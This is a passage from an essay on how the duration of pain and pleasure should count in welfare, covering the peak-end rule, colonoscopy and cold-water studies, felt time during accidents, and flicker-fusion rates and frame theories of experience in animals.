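This is weaker evidence against summing than the cold-water experiment, because the patients with the longer procedure may not have had more pain in total. They averaged 3.5 points over 27.6 minutes, and the others averaged 3.7 points over 26.8 minutes. Multiplying average pain by duration gives totals of about 97 and 99. The differences in average pain and duration were not statistically significant.

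Across all the patients, the rating of total discomfort correlated at 0.56 with average pain, 0.44 with peak pain and only 0.10 with duration. Average pain and duration were unrelated, and each varied from patient to patient by roughly half its mean, so a rating of total pain would have depended about equally on both. But their ratings depended almost entirely on intensity, even though the patients were asked to rate "the total discomfort". The ending was not especially important, since pain in the last three minutes correlated with the rating about as strongly (0.33) as pain in the first three (0.32).

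The trial was mainly meant to test whether a better memory would bring patients back for another colonoscopy. Over about five years, 53% of patients who had the added interval returned, compared with 48% of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It became statistically significant only after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for medical history, the reason for the procedure and what the doctor had found. The benefit seemed to be confined to patients who were otherwise unlikely to return. Among them, 43% came back after the longer procedure, compared with 32% after the ordinary one.

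### Where the pattern holds and where it fails

Recent work has found limits to the peak-end rule. According to *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, peak and end predict people's judgments soon after an event but become less useful between three and seven weeks later, when people rely more on general knowledge of such events. It also describes research in three countries in which people judged whole days. The average of their feelings, weighted by how long each lasted, predicted these judgments best, and how the day ended hardly mattered. This finding is compatible with summing, because all days are about the same length, so the day with the higher average also has the higher total.

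*Affective integration in climate change communication* lists recent replications with emotional pictures, smells and demanding memory tasks, and reports that the peak and the end seem to matter more in longer sequences. Shadmehr (2013) describes a similar finding from an experiment on effort, where people preferred producing a force that tapered off gradually to one that stopped quickly, even though the gradual one meant working for longer.

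Mason, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs between remembering and online evaluation in retrospective evaluation*, treat duration neglect as a sign that people average when they should usually sum. In an earlier study, they showed people sequences of amounts of money and found that only a few judged a sequence purely by the amounts they could recall. Most seemed to keep a running average, or to combine one with memory. In the first of their new experiments, people who knew they might have to value a sequence of seven numbers remembered 50% of them, compared with 61% for people who only had to remember. This suggests that the first group was working out a value as the numbers appeared. If people do the same with pain, they can leave duration out of their judgment before memory has had time to fade. But the new experiment defined a sequence's value as its average, so the results can't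 show that people prefer averages to sums.

The largest review, *All's well that ends (and peaks) well* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022), combined 174 results and found a correlation of 0.58 between peak-end scores and people's later judgments of an experience. The plain average of the experience predicted those judgments about as well, and duration had almost no effect. So the evidence that people neglect duration is stronger than the evidence that they attend to the peak and the end in particular.

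The peak-end rule has also failed for small pleasures. In an earlier study, people who received a very desirable gift were less satisfied if a less desirable one followed. Mah and Bernstein tried to repeat this finding in three experiments with 988 people aged 2 to 97, but did not find the effect in any age group (*No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults*, 2019). Averaging makes the same prediction here, so the result counts against both. Perhaps people find it easier to add up two gifts than two stretches of pain.

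### Do people reject the sum or lose track of it?

The students' choice has two possible explanations. One is that they do not care about the sum, and may care instead about how an experience ends or about its average. The other, Kahneman's, is that people want the experience with less pain but choose the wrong one because they have only remembered utility to go by, which is how good or bad they judge an episode to have been when looking back. He distinguishes this from experienced utility, which is how the episode feels as it happens.

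Kahneman and colleagues call the students' choice a mistake because it breaks a rule they think almost everyone would accept, namely that adding pain to the end of an experience can only make it worse. Fredrickson and Kahneman think this rule has the force of a logical principle. To make adding up pain seem natural, they also give the example of painful daily injections, where nine seem worse than seven by the pain of two.

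The students' answers partly support Kahneman. None of them mentioned an advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile, and one muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." Most of those who chose the long trial seem to have believed that it had hurt less, which they would have had no need to believe if they had knowingly accepted more pain for a better ending. However, the students compared the trials only after choosing, so some may have adjusted their answers to justify the choice.

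Kahneman and colleagues also suggest a test, which they did not run. Suppose a student has had his hand in the water for 60 seconds, and the experimenter offers him either a dry towel or another 30 seconds in slowly warming water. They believe he would take the towel, which is very plausible. If so, he doesn't value the milder ending enough to suffer for it at the time.

Bad memory can't be the whole explanation, because the people who preferred 2-5-8-4 to 2-5-8 were reading numbers and had no pain to remember. *Decision-making with distorted memory* (2021) also includes short but happy lives among the cases that fit the peak-end rule. People tend to rate a very happy life that stops suddenly above one that continues into mildly pleasant years, which is the opposite of what the sum view recommends for Haydn at 77. Kahneman and colleagues can explain such cases if the fault lies in how people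 evaluate experiences and not only in what they remember. They think people judge an experience by a few striking moments and pay little attention to its length, even when they know it. That is still a mistake if people would change their minds once someone pointed out the length, but it begins to look like a value if they would not.

### Choosing with the facts in view

A better test is to tell people exactly how long each pain will last and what they will remember. In *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory*, Shardlow, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 325 adults to imagine having a brain disease that comes in two equally serious forms. Treating one form causes an hour of intense pain that the patient will remember from the next day on, while treating the other causes ten hours of intense pain that the patient will never remember. The researchers showed people a timeline of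 each treatment and excluded anyone who failed questions about the details.

When the treatment was still to come, only 19 of 163 people preferred the ten hours. Almost nine in ten wanted less pain, even though it would leave them with a worse memory. Neither averaging nor the peak-end rule can explain this, because both score ten hours of pain the same as one hour of equally intense pain. If people cared only about remembered utility, they would have chosen the ten hours.

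So most people do care about duration when someone points it out, as Kahneman's explanation requires. But the experiment doesn't show that they add up pain exactly. Someone who thinks each further hour matters less than the one before would also choose one hour over ten. The pain was also imaginary, and some people may have wanted to avoid dreading a ten-hour treatment as well as the treatment itself.

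People divided more evenly when the treatment was already over and they were waiting to hear which one they had received. Of 81 people, 33 hoped for the ten forgotten hours. When Shardlow and colleagues repeated this condition with 89 new people and let them say they had no preference, 42 hoped for the remembered hour, 29 for the ten forgotten hours, and 18 had no preference. Ten of the 29 said that pain they couldn't remember had, in some sense, not happened to them.

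The researchers then asked how much longer the preferred treatment would have to be before people would switch. About a quarter of those who hoped for the remembered hour would switch only when it had grown to ten hours, the same length as the other treatment. They cared about duration first, and about memory only when the durations were equal. About 60% of those who preferred to forget would switch by the time their ten hours had become 25. But about a quarter of each group said they would never switch.

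Parfit had already argued that people care much less about pain once it is over. He imagined waking up in hospital, not knowing whether he had undergone ten hours of painful surgery yesterday and forgotten it, or would undergo one hour tomorrow. He thought people would hope for the ten hours yesterday, even though that would mean more pain in their lives overall. Shardlow and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which most adults preferred ten painful events in the past to one in the future if they would never remember them. When their memories were about to return, the adults had no clear preference.

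This departs from the sum view, in which an hour of pain counts the same whether it is past or future. It makes little difference to what people should do next, because they cannot change the pain they have already had. Someone who sums only what lies ahead will make the same choices about whether to go on as someone who sums their whole life.

### Adding pain to improve a memory

If a milder ending leaves a patient with a better memory of a painful episode, a doctor may have a reason to prolong the pain. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, presents this as a moral problem, since the patient will suffer more but judge the whole episode less bad. Kahneman and colleagues point out that patients would give conflicting answers about what they want. Few would agree in advance to extra pain whose only benefit was a better memory. But patients who had been through both versions would generally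 choose the longer one again, and we usually trust people more when they have experienced both options.

The first answer doesn't automatically follow from the sum view, because remembering is also an experience and can be unpleasant. In the cold-water experiment, discomfort averaged about 7 during the extra half-minute, which added 7 × 0.5 = 3.5 to the total. If the better ending made each later minute of remembering one point less unpleasant, a student would have to spend more than three and a half minutes thinking about the trial to have less discomfort overall. Few people will think about cold water for that long, but someone might relive a frightening operation for years. The total should also include any illness that a patient avoids by coming back for another examination.

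In *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, Armitage (2025) accepts that patients might benefit from a longer procedure but thinks doctors should not prolong one without telling them. Most patients would consider extra pain with no immediate medical purpose important, so a doctor who hides it makes a decision that belongs to the patient. Telling patients might remove the benefit, and Armitage says researchers still need to find out whether it does.

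He also argues that doctors cannot excuse the pain as a side effect, because they use the longer pain as a means to a better memory. This seems less convincing, because the mildness of the last minutes improves the memory, not their painfulness. On the peak-end rule, a painless ending would work even better, as long as the patient counted it as part of the procedure. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that relief leaves a better memory if the patient feels it where the pain happened than if they move somewhere else at once. If they are right, a doctor could improve the ending without adding pain by taking the instrument out and letting the patient rest on the table for three minutes.

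## The accident that seems to last for minutes

Patients who look back on a colonoscopy pay little attention to how long it took, but survivors of accidents often remember a few seconds as very long. One student, whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour, said afterwards, "It seemed like five minutes before the car came to a stop," though only a few seconds had passed. Russell Noyes and Roy Kletti, who collected such accounts in the 1970s, published the student's story. Mogensen uses it to ask whether actual or felt duration matters for welfare.

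Suppose the driver broke a wrist as the skid began, and the pain stayed at −1 a second until the car stopped five seconds later. The pain adds up to −5 if we count seconds on the clock, and to −300 if we count the five minutes the skid seemed to last.

Experiences like the driver's are common in accidents. *Time slows down during accidents* (Arstila, 2012) describes two studies by Noyes and Kletti, who surveyed 85 survivors in one and 101 in the other. About three-quarters said time had slowed down, and nearly as many said their thoughts had sped up. A jet pilot recalled going through more than a dozen actions in about three seconds when a launch went wrong. In the first survey, 80% of the people who believed they were about to die reported the slowing, compared with 65% of the others.

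Arstila doubts that a few seconds can literally feel like five minutes. He thinks people give such figures because the experience was so strange that they had trouble judging how long it lasted. So the total of −300 probably greatly overstates the driver's pain. But if the skid felt even twice as long as it was, the driver's total pain might still have been twice the amount calculated from clock time.

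### How fast time feels and how long it seems

Felt duration, or how long the skid seemed to the driver while it was happening, might matter. But if the driver only concluded afterwards that the skid had taken five minutes, the mistake was in judged duration and made the pain no worse.

Psychologists measure judged duration by asking people how long something lasted, and they study felt duration by asking how fast time seems to be passing. Droit-Volet and Wearden (2016), in *Passage of Time Judgments Are Not Duration Judgments*, asked 14 students and 13 people in their late sixties and early seventies both questions. Participants carried smartphones for five days and received eight alerts a day. At each alert, they estimated the lengths of three sounds, none longer than 1.65 seconds, then tried to produce sounds of a given length. They also rated how fast time was passing compared with the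 clock, from 1 (much slower) to 7 (much faster), and answered questions about their mood and what they were doing.

In both age groups, how fast people felt time was passing was unrelated to how long they judged the sounds to be. Time felt faster when they were happier and slower when they were sadder, but neither mood had a significant effect on these judgments. Droit-Volet and Wearden also cite research in which depressed patients feel time dragging but judge durations about as well as anyone else.

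These sounds were much shorter than most of the experiences people care about, and over longer periods the two measures seem to be related. *Mindfulness meditation, time judgment and time experience*, which asked people about a 30-minute exercise, found significant correlations between them. But meditation made people say that time had gone faster whether it shortened or lengthened their estimates of duration, so felt and judged duration don't always change together.

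The ratings may not capture a feeling. Mogensen cites Wearden and other psychologists, who warn that someone who says an evening flew by may only have looked at a clock and found it was later than they thought. They would then be inferring that the evening went quickly, not reporting a feeling they had during it. The same doubt applies to the driver, who described the skid after it was over.

### An experiment in free fall

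If time really slowed down for the driver the way it does in a slow-motion film, the driver should have been able to see things that are normally too quick to see. Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman (2007), in *Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?*, tested this by dropping people backwards from a tower at an amusement park in Dallas. They fell 31 metres in 2.49 seconds and landed in a net.

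Seven people watched someone else fall, then imagined doing it themselves and timed the imagined fall with a stopwatch. After their own fall, they timed it from memory. The average estimate rose from 2.17 seconds to 2.96, an increase of 36%.

To test whether vision speeds up during a fall, Stetson and colleagues built a forearm display that switched rapidly between a number and its negative image, in which the lit and unlit dots change places. At slow rates people can read the number, but above a certain rate the two images blend into a uniform patch. The researchers measured this limit for each of 20 people, then set the display to switch slightly faster during the fall. If vision had sped up by 36%, the people falling should have read about 79% of the digits correctly. They did much worse, and no better than people who took the same test on the ground.

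Stetson and colleagues conclude that fear doesn't slow down time as a whole. They suggest that a frightening event leaves richer memories, which people later take as a sign that it lasted longer. If so, the driver's five minutes are an estimate made from memory, and the broken wrist hurt no more than it would have in any other five seconds.

The eyesight test is good evidence against the idea that people see in slow motion, but the experiment only weakly supports the memory explanation. The first estimate was 13% below the true length of the fall and the second was 19% above it, so about two-fifths of the increase comes from people imagining too short a fall beforehand. Nobody gave a second estimate without having fallen, so the experiment can't show whether fear was responsible. The falls were also planned and safe, while Noyes and Kletti thought surprise was one of the main triggers. Finally,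 the 36% increase is tiny compared with the change the driver described.

Most survivors don't think the slowing happens in memory. Scientific American's *Why Time ‘Slows’ When You’re in Danger* describes an unpublished poll on 280 experiences of stretched time, in which 87% of people said the experience was real and happened at the time, and fewer than 3% thought it was an illusion. The poll can't settle whether they are right, because someone whose memory had stretched the event would probably say the same.

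### When thought outruns the world

Arstila and the philosopher Ian Phillips think that time really does feel slower in an accident, and that the cause is faster thought. Suppose a driver normally has two or three thoughts in the time a car takes to slide across a lane. If the driver has twenty instead, the car seems to crawl. One of Noyes and Kletti's survivors gave much the same explanation, saying that their own movements seemed extremely slow compared with the speed of thought.

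Phillips (2013) argues in *Perceiving the Passing of Time* that we perceive how long events last only in relation to other things, including the stream of our own conscious thoughts. On this view, the driver need not have misperceived anything, because the skid did last a long time relative to the thoughts that went with it. On Arstila's account, people notice the change less directly, by finding that they can shift their attention, react and begin new actions more often than usual while the same outside events unfold. He suggests that a brain system that releases the chemical norepinephrine speeds up these processes in an emergency. He also thinks people get used to whatever speed is normal for them, which would explain why the world looks slow only in unusual circumstances.

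This theory fits the result of the free-fall experiment, because faster thought doesn't require faster eyesight. The experiment doesn't confirm the theory, though, because it didn't measure how fast anyone was thinking. The theory can explain how the pilot did so much in three seconds, which richer memories formed during the event could not. It doesn't easily explain why some survivors report unusually sharp sight or hearing.

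On this theory, only part of the driver's mind runs faster, and the theory doesn't imply that the pain speeds up too. Counting moments of pain can therefore give the same total for the broken wrist as using the clock, −5. The total changes only if felt duration matters in its own right.

### Does faster thought make a pain worse?

Mogensen finds the speed-of-thought theory attractive and argues that, if it is right, felt duration doesn't matter in itself. Two people might have equally intense pain for the same five seconds, while one person's thoughts, memories and mental images race and the other's go at their usual speed. According to the theory, this difference in speed is all there is to the difference in felt duration, and it is hard to see why it alone should make the first person's pain worse.

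Someone might reply that a correct description of a thing can hide its importance. If pain turned out to be a certain pattern of nerve cells firing, a description of the firing would not move us, yet pain would matter as much as before. Similarly, the speed of thought may sound trivial only because it is an unfamiliar way to describe felt duration.

Mogensen answers that it is controversial whether pain is nothing more than brain activity. The speed-of-thought theory explains felt duration in terms of conscious thoughts, which we know from our own experience, so if they seem unimportant, the technical language of neuroscience isn't the reason. Besides, we know what pain is like and why it matters before we have any theory of it. We have a much weaker grasp of felt duration, which is why Mogensen looks for a theory of it.

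This answer is persuasive, but it relies on felt duration being the same thing as the speed of thought. Racing thoughts might instead cause a separate feeling that time is slow, and Mogensen's argument wouldn't apply to that feeling. The feeling could then be unpleasant, as when somebody in a dentist's chair feels that the drilling will never end. But a sum of reward would already include that unpleasantness as part of how bad each moment feels.

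Mogensen also accepts that thoughts can make pain more intense. Pain depends partly on attention and expectation, and it gets worse when people imagine the worst outcomes. If the driver's racing thoughts were all about losing the hand, they might raise the pain from −1 a second to −2, for a total of −10. The pain would then be worse because it was more intense, not because it felt longer. Multiplying by the felt duration as well would count the effect of the thoughts twice, which is close to the mistake that worried Edgeworth.

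Racing thoughts can also have the opposite effect. Taylor studied 74 reports of stretched time in *When Seconds Turn into Minutes*. According to The Psychologist, 40 involved accidents, most people described the experience as positive, and almost all of them felt calm. A driver who is calmly working out how to steer may hardly notice a broken wrist. In that case, the pain that seemed to last five minutes would be less bad than the pain from the same injury on an ordinary afternoon.

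### How much of a person the pain happens to

*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis in bioethics, defends felt duration against Mogensen. It accepts the speed-of-thought theory over a rival theory that experience comes in separate frames, but argues that we misjudge the theory's importance because we picture the wrong thoughts. When we imagine thinking faster, we imagine a racing mind, which is fairly ordinary. Suppose instead that someone could speed up our thoughts one kind at a time. At first we would notice our thoughts racing, but at some point the world would seem to move in slow motion. The thesis suggests that the thoughts sped up at that point are the ones that make up the person having the experience.

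The thesis then distinguishes two views of well-being. On the "container view", what matters is how much well-being the world contains, and people matter only as the places where it is found. On the "subject view", people matter first, and well-being is good because it is good *for* someone. According to the thesis, the container view leads naturally to measuring duration by clock time. The thesis argues that on the subject view we should instead measure how much of the person an experience happens to, and this amount grows faster when the relevant thoughts run faster.

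In the thesis's notation, E(t) is the value of the experience at clock time t, and T(t) is the amount of "subject" that has passed by then. The total value is ∫E(t)dt on the container view and ∫E(t)T′(t)dt on the subject view, where T′(t) is how fast the subject unfolds. For the driver, E is −1 a second for five seconds. On the subject view, the total is −5 if T′ has its usual value of 1 and −15 if T′ rises to 3, although the pain at each instant is the same.

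This has the same form as the sum that counts moments instead of seconds, with T′ in place of running speed. But T′ describes only the thoughts that make the world look slow, not the whole mind. The hard part is showing that T′ is the right quantity to multiply by.

The distinction between the two views doesn't show this. Someone can believe that pain matters only because it is bad for the person who has it, and still measure it by the clock. The driver is one person at any speed of thought, and it isn't obvious that thinking faster creates more of the driver for the pain to happen to. According to the thesis, neither view strictly requires either measure of time, and two meanings of "happening to" should not be confused. In one sense, an experience happens to the thoughts that process it. In the other, it happens to whatever it counts for or against, which might be something else.

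Mogensen objected that people may have as much reason to identify with their feelings as with their thoughts. The thesis treats this objection as hard to answer. A machine that thinks but feels nothing seems hollow, whereas a creature with feelings and hardly any thoughts can still suffer. If a person is their feelings, thinking faster does not increase how much of the person is in pain.

The thesis responds by questioning how we measure feelings. Suppose a brain processes a fixed amount of a hormone, and we slow the whole brain down. It still processes the same amount, only over a longer time. If we measured how much hormone was in use at each instant and added up the instants, we would get a larger figure, but that would be an odd way to measure the amount of hormone. On the thesis's view, adding up pain by clock time may be odd in the same way, and we should instead measure how much experience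 flows through the mind, as we measure how much water flows through a pipe.

That is an interesting argument for counting a mind's activity when the whole mind changes speed. It doesn't apply to the driver, because the driver's thoughts speed up but the processing of pain apparently does not. If we measure pain by how much flows through the mind, like water through a pipe, the driver had no more of it than usual. The thesis lists among its unsolved problems that the part of the mind that sets the rate of consciousness may not be the part that explains why time seems slow.

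Its most appealing example has the same limitation. In a scene borrowed from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*, readers imagine that someone lifts a headset off them and tells them their whole life was an arcade game that took a few minutes. Few people would accept that their loves and sufferings had counted for only a few minutes of well-being. The player really went through decades' worth of feelings, rather than just having false memories of a long life. The driver did not, so one can believe that the life in the game mattered as much as it seemed to and still think that the driver's pain lasted five seconds.

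### If pain drags and pleasure flies

Felt duration might explain a puzzling claim about happiness and suffering. Jamie Mayerfeld, a political theorist, holds that happiness would not make up for very intense suffering, even if it were equally intense and lasted just as long. G. E. Moore and Thomas Hurka also think that pain is worse than equal pleasure is good. Mogensen notes that this difference can seem to have no explanation.

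If felt duration is the right measure, it can explain Mayerfeld's claim. Suppose someone suffers for ten minutes at −10 a minute and is happy for ten minutes at +10 a minute. By the clock, these cancel out. But if the suffering feels like twelve minutes and the happiness like eight, the total is −120 + 80 = −40. To make up for the suffering, the happiness would have to last fifteen minutes by the clock. Mayerfeld's claim would then be true when duration is measured by the clock, but there would be no deeper difference between pleasure and pain.

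Some evidence supports this. Mogensen cites studies in which pain made time seem drawn out for both patients and experimental volunteers. In Droit-Volet and Wearden's study, each extra point of happiness on a seven-point scale raised the felt speed of time by 0.28 points among the students and 0.12 among the older people. Each extra point of sadness lowered it by 0.23 and 0.13, respectively. These effects are modest, and nobody knows how to convert a rating of "a little faster" into minutes.

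Other findings don't fit the rule that bad times drag and good times fly. *Anxiety makes time pass quicker while fear has no effect* reports the two results in its title and gives the everyday example of someone rushing to meet a deadline. The students felt time pass faster when they were more excited and slower when they were more relaxed. If felt duration determined the weight of an experience, an hour of quiet contentment would count for more than an equally pleasant hour at a party, and an anxious hour would count for less than an equally unpleasant hour of boredom. Mayerfeld doesn't make an exception for suffering that goes by quickly.

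We can test this explanation by comparing ten minutes of agony with equally intense bliss that lasts long enough to *feel* as long. If the bliss then seems to make up for the agony, felt duration may explain Mayerfeld's claim. Many people would probably still refuse the exchange, in which case the asymmetry must have another source. Agony and bliss could really differ in value, or people might find it hard to imagine a pleasure as intense as agony and compare the agony with something milder.

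People usually say that an evening flew by because they enjoyed it. On this explanation, an agent that counted felt duration would have to regard the shortening as a loss, and might want to keep checking the clock to make a good evening feel longer, provided that this didn't spoil the fun. If its future held an hour of happiness for every equally intense hour of suffering, it would also rather stop living, because the suffering would feel longer, whereas an agent that added up reward by the clock would not mind whether it continued.

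## Minds that run faster than ours: insects, birds and digital minds

A driver in a skid may think unusually fast for a few seconds. Some animals' minds may run faster than ours for their whole lives, and a mind on a computer could in principle run thousands of times faster. For these cases we need the same-clock comparison, in which two minds live through the same hour but one has more experience in it. If a person and a fly hurt equally badly for an hour, and the fly experiences five times as many moments, it might have five times as much pain.

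The fly knows only its own speed, so time presumably seems to it to pass neither slowly nor quickly. Mogensen therefore looks for whatever changes in people when time seems to slow down, and asks whether its normal level differs between kinds of mind. The speed of thought is a poor candidate because nobody has a unit for comparing how much thinking a fly does with how much a person does. It is easier to measure how finely an animal's senses divide up time.

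### How fast a light can flicker

When a lamp flashes fast enough, it looks like a steady light. Scientists call the rate at which this happens the critical flicker-fusion frequency and give it in hertz, or flashes per second. For people it is about 60 Hz. Mogensen reports 146 Hz for the pied flycatcher, a small songbird, and 200 to 350 Hz for honeybees, dragonflies and flies. A flycatcher would therefore see flicker in a lamp that flashes 100 times a second, which looks steady to us.

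The other animals in the table below come from a 2020 report by Jason Schukraft for Rethink Priorities, a research organization. The report is part of a series meant to help animal advocates decide which species to focus their resources on. The last column shows how many minutes of human experience an hour of an animal's life would equal if its experience sped up in exact proportion to its eyesight. Because the human frequency is 60 hertz, this number is the same as the animal's frequency in hertz.

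| Animal | Flicker-fusion frequency | Human equivalent of one hour, if experience kept pace with eyesight |
|---|---|---|
| European eel | 14 Hz | 14 minutes |
| Common cuttlefish | 42 Hz | 42 minutes |
| Human | 60 Hz | 1 hour |
| Common octopus | 72 Hz | 1 hour 12 minutes |
| Chicken | 87 Hz | 1 hour 27 minutes |
| Pied flycatcher | 146 Hz | 2 hours 26 minutes |
| Honeybees, dragonflies and flies | 200–350 Hz | 3 hours 20 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes |

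The last column is only an illustration, and Schukraft doesn't convert eyesight into welfare this directly. About two-thirds of the animals scientists have tested score lower than people, but those animals aren't a representative sample.

Some animals also act almost too fast for people to follow. An assassin fly takes 6 to 9 milliseconds to process an image and prepare to act on it, while the light-sensitive cells in a human eye take 30 to 60 milliseconds just to begin signalling the brain. The fly's hunt lasts about a quarter of a second, and people need slow-motion film to see what happened.

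### Schukraft's case for counting moments

Two animals can receive the same electric shock and feel different amounts of pain. Most people think the felt pain is what matters, not the strength of the shock. Schukraft argues that we should treat duration the same way. If one animal has more moments of pain in an hour than another, its pain feels longer, which he thinks makes it worse. He calculates the value of an experience by multiplying how good or bad it feels by how long it seems to last.

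The comparison with intensity isn't exact, because how long the pain lasts in seconds is a fact about the pain itself, unlike the strength of the shock. Someone can therefore insist on felt intensity and still measure duration in seconds. Schukraft's argument does show that we shouldn't use the length of the *shock*, because the pain may stop sooner or go on longer.

He is interested in how fast a species' minds normally run. A dull afternoon can seem to crawl, but people don't appear to walk in slow motion during it, and he doesn't think it contains more moments than usual.

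If he is right, speed multiplies everything an animal feels, good and bad. Speed differs in this way from many other traits that might raise a species' capacity for welfare. Emotional sophistication, for example, may make people capable of extreme joy and despair, but a person may spend a whole life feeling neither. A fast mind has more experience in every waking hour, however mild.

Counting moments would also change how people rank animals. Researchers who compare the moral importance of species often count neurons, which favours large brains. Counting moments would favour small, dense brains, because signals take less time to travel between neurons that are close together. A grey parrot has roughly as many neurons as an owl monkey in a brain about half the size.

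Schukraft estimated a 70% chance that species differ in their experience of time in a way that matters morally. He meant that some animals spend at least half their waking lives with minds running at least twice as fast as those of some other animals. He didn't expect another hundred hours of research to move his estimate by more than ten percentage points, but thought new experiments could push it below 50% or above 90%. His best guess was that the fastest species' minds run at most a hundred times as fast as the slowest, with people near the middle. He thought songbirds and honeybees probably have between two and ten times as many moments of experience per second as people.

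On those figures, an hour of pain for a songbird would count as much as two to ten hours of equally intense pain for a person. Mogensen points out that we might also underestimate the welfare in short animal lives. Three years of a songbird's life would contain as much experience as 6 to 30 human years, which would make a pleasant life better, and an unpleasant one worse, than its length suggests. But the 70% figure only concerns whether speeds differ, so someone can accept it and still think that welfare should be weighed by clock time.

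### Why a fast eye may not mean a fast mind

Schukraft cautions that flicker fusion measures vision, so it is a poor guide to animals that rely on other senses, such as bats, which use hearing, and rats, which use their whiskers. Animals that live in dim light also tend to have low scores. A low score therefore doesn't show that an animal has a slow mind.

A high score on a test of visual speed doesn't show that an animal has fast conscious experience. Much of what the senses take in never becomes conscious, and faster eyesight might only serve faster reflexes. A hummingbird adjusts its wings extremely quickly, but probably without being aware of it. In the free-fall experiment, the fall seemed longer to people even though their eyesight was no faster.

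The same problem affects reaction times. The smallest land mammals react about 17 times as fast as the largest, and some flies startle within 5 milliseconds. But people pull a hand off a hot stove before they feel any pain, so an animal can react quickly without having quick experiences. Small animals also move faster. Relative to how long each animal's movements take, the largest land mammals' reaction times are only about twice as long as those of the smallest.

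Birdsong may be better evidence, because birds probably hear and answer one another consciously. Zebra finch calls contain patterns that repeat every 1.5 to 2 milliseconds, too fast for human hearing to pick out. Some scientists who study birds have suggested that birds' hearing in effect stretches time. Schukraft's alternative explanation is that birds may just be better at processing birdsong, as a native speaker can follow rapid speech that a learner can't, without seeing anyone's lips move more slowly. The comparison is imperfect, because the learner will improve with practice, while people will probably never hear what a finch hears.

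Schukraft responds by using many measures at once. He lists thirteen, including the speed of nerve signals, and gives weight to an estimate only when independent measures agree. Such agreement makes it more likely that something in a songbird really is faster, but it doesn't show whether that is the bird's experience or the processing that comes before it.

### Does experience come in frames?

To infer more experience from faster senses, we need a theory of what experience is made of. In 1864, the naturalist Karl Ernst von Baer proposed that it consists of separate frames, like those of a film, and that we judge how long things take by how quickly the frames follow one another. The philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme defends a modern version, which she calls the quantum theory of felt duration (it is unrelated to quantum physics). On this theory, each frame presents a very short stretch of time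 as a single whole and always feels like one unit of time, whatever happens in it. How long an event feels is determined by the number of frames it takes up.

Merino-Rajme thinks we form a rough impression of how many frames have passed. This seems doubtful, because experience doesn't feel divided into pieces. Mogensen thinks the theory doesn't need this assumption. If someone's frames sped up, they might notice because they could suddenly see details that are usually a blur, such as a fly correcting its course.

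Some evidence supports the theory. In films, a wheel can seem to turn backwards because each frame catches it just short of a full turn. People sometimes see the same illusion when they look directly at a spinning disc in steady light, which suggests that the eye and brain also take samples.

A 2020 experiment by Herzog and colleagues used a stream of vertical lines, some of which had a small sideways offset. Two opposite offsets cancelled out if they came within 450 milliseconds of each other, so people saw neither. The researchers then showed three offsets, at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds. The second cancelled with the first but not with the third, although the second and third were only 160 milliseconds apart. If the brain combined everything from the last 450 milliseconds and kept updating the result, the second and third should have affected each other too. The finding makes sense if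 the brain closes one window of time before it opens the next.

Other researchers link frames to the alpha rhythm, electrical activity in the brain that repeats 8 to 12 times a second. When the rhythm is slower, people are worse at telling apart events that come close together. Mioni and colleagues changed the rhythm's speed by applying an electric current to the scalp, and this changed how long people judged a stimulus to last. These judgments don't show that anything felt longer, though.

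The theory is still controversial, and a critical review by White in 2018 found the evidence unpersuasive. Even if experience does have frames, estimates of their number vary widely. Windows of 450 milliseconds would give about 8,000 frames an hour, an alpha rhythm of ten cycles a second would give 36,000, and flicker fusion at 60 Hz would give 216,000. To compare a person with a flycatcher, we need only the ratio between their frame rates, but that ratio might depend on which measure we use. Schukraft notes that human vision has several different limits, unlike a video camera with its single frame rate.

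### Why more frames might make a pain worse

Suppose that experience comes in frames and that a flycatcher has more of them per second than we do. Mogensen argues that this would not by itself make the bird's pain worse. He rejects counting each frame of pain as one unit, because a mind with continuous experience would have no clear number of frames.

Counting frames gives absurd results when we compare a continuous mind with one that has frames. If an hour of unbroken agony in the continuous mind is a single frame, it is less bad than a second of the same agony in a flycatcher. If it contains uncountably many frames, the briefest twinge in a continuous mind is worse than all the pain that flycatchers have ever felt. If the number of frames is undefined, we can't compare the two. Mogensen concludes that anyone who thinks frames matter has to explain why dividing a pain into more of them would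 make it worse.

One possible explanation is that a fast mind feels details that a slow mind blurs together. Suppose an injury sends a signal that switches rapidly between 10 and 2. A slow mind might feel a steady 6, while a fast mind feels the 10s and the 2s separately. If the badness of pain is the square of its intensity, the slow mind's pain has a badness of 36, and the fast mind's pain has an average badness of (100 + 4) ÷ 2 = 52, which is worse. But we don't know that a slow mind would feel the average. And if the signal is a steady 6, the badness is 36 for both minds, however many frames the fast one has.

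A more general explanation is that there are gaps between frames. On this view, someone who seems to be in constant pain has short bursts of pain separated by moments of unconsciousness that they never notice. If the bursts come more often and each lasts as long as before, the gaps shrink and pain fills more of each second, which would certainly be worse.

If each frame lasts x milliseconds and each gap lasts y, pain fills x/(x + y) of the time. It can't fill more than all of the time, so a higher frame rate can make the pain worse by a factor of at most (x + y)/x = 1 + y/x. Nobody knows the true values, but if frames last 20 milliseconds and gaps last 30, there are 20 frames a second and the limit is 1 + 30/20 = 2.5.

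| Frames per second | Time in pain each second, if frames keep their length | Time in pain each second, if frames shorten in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| 40 | 0.8 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| 50 | 1 second | 0.4 seconds |
| 20,000 | 1 second at most, since the frames have to shorten to fit | 0.4 seconds |

The mind in the last row runs 1,000 times as fast as the one in the first, but its pain is at most 2.5 times as bad. For its pain to be 1,000 times as bad, the gaps between the slow mind's frames would have to be 999 times as long as the frames. A person who seemed to be in constant pain would then really be in pain for only a thousandth of the time.

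The right-hand column shows another weakness. We have no particular reason to think that frames stay the same length when they come more often, especially across species. If they shorten in proportion, the faster mind is in pain for the same fraction of each second as the slower one. There may also be no gaps between frames. Mogensen compares experience to a modern screen, which holds each picture until the next one replaces it. In that case y is zero, and a higher frame rate makes no difference.

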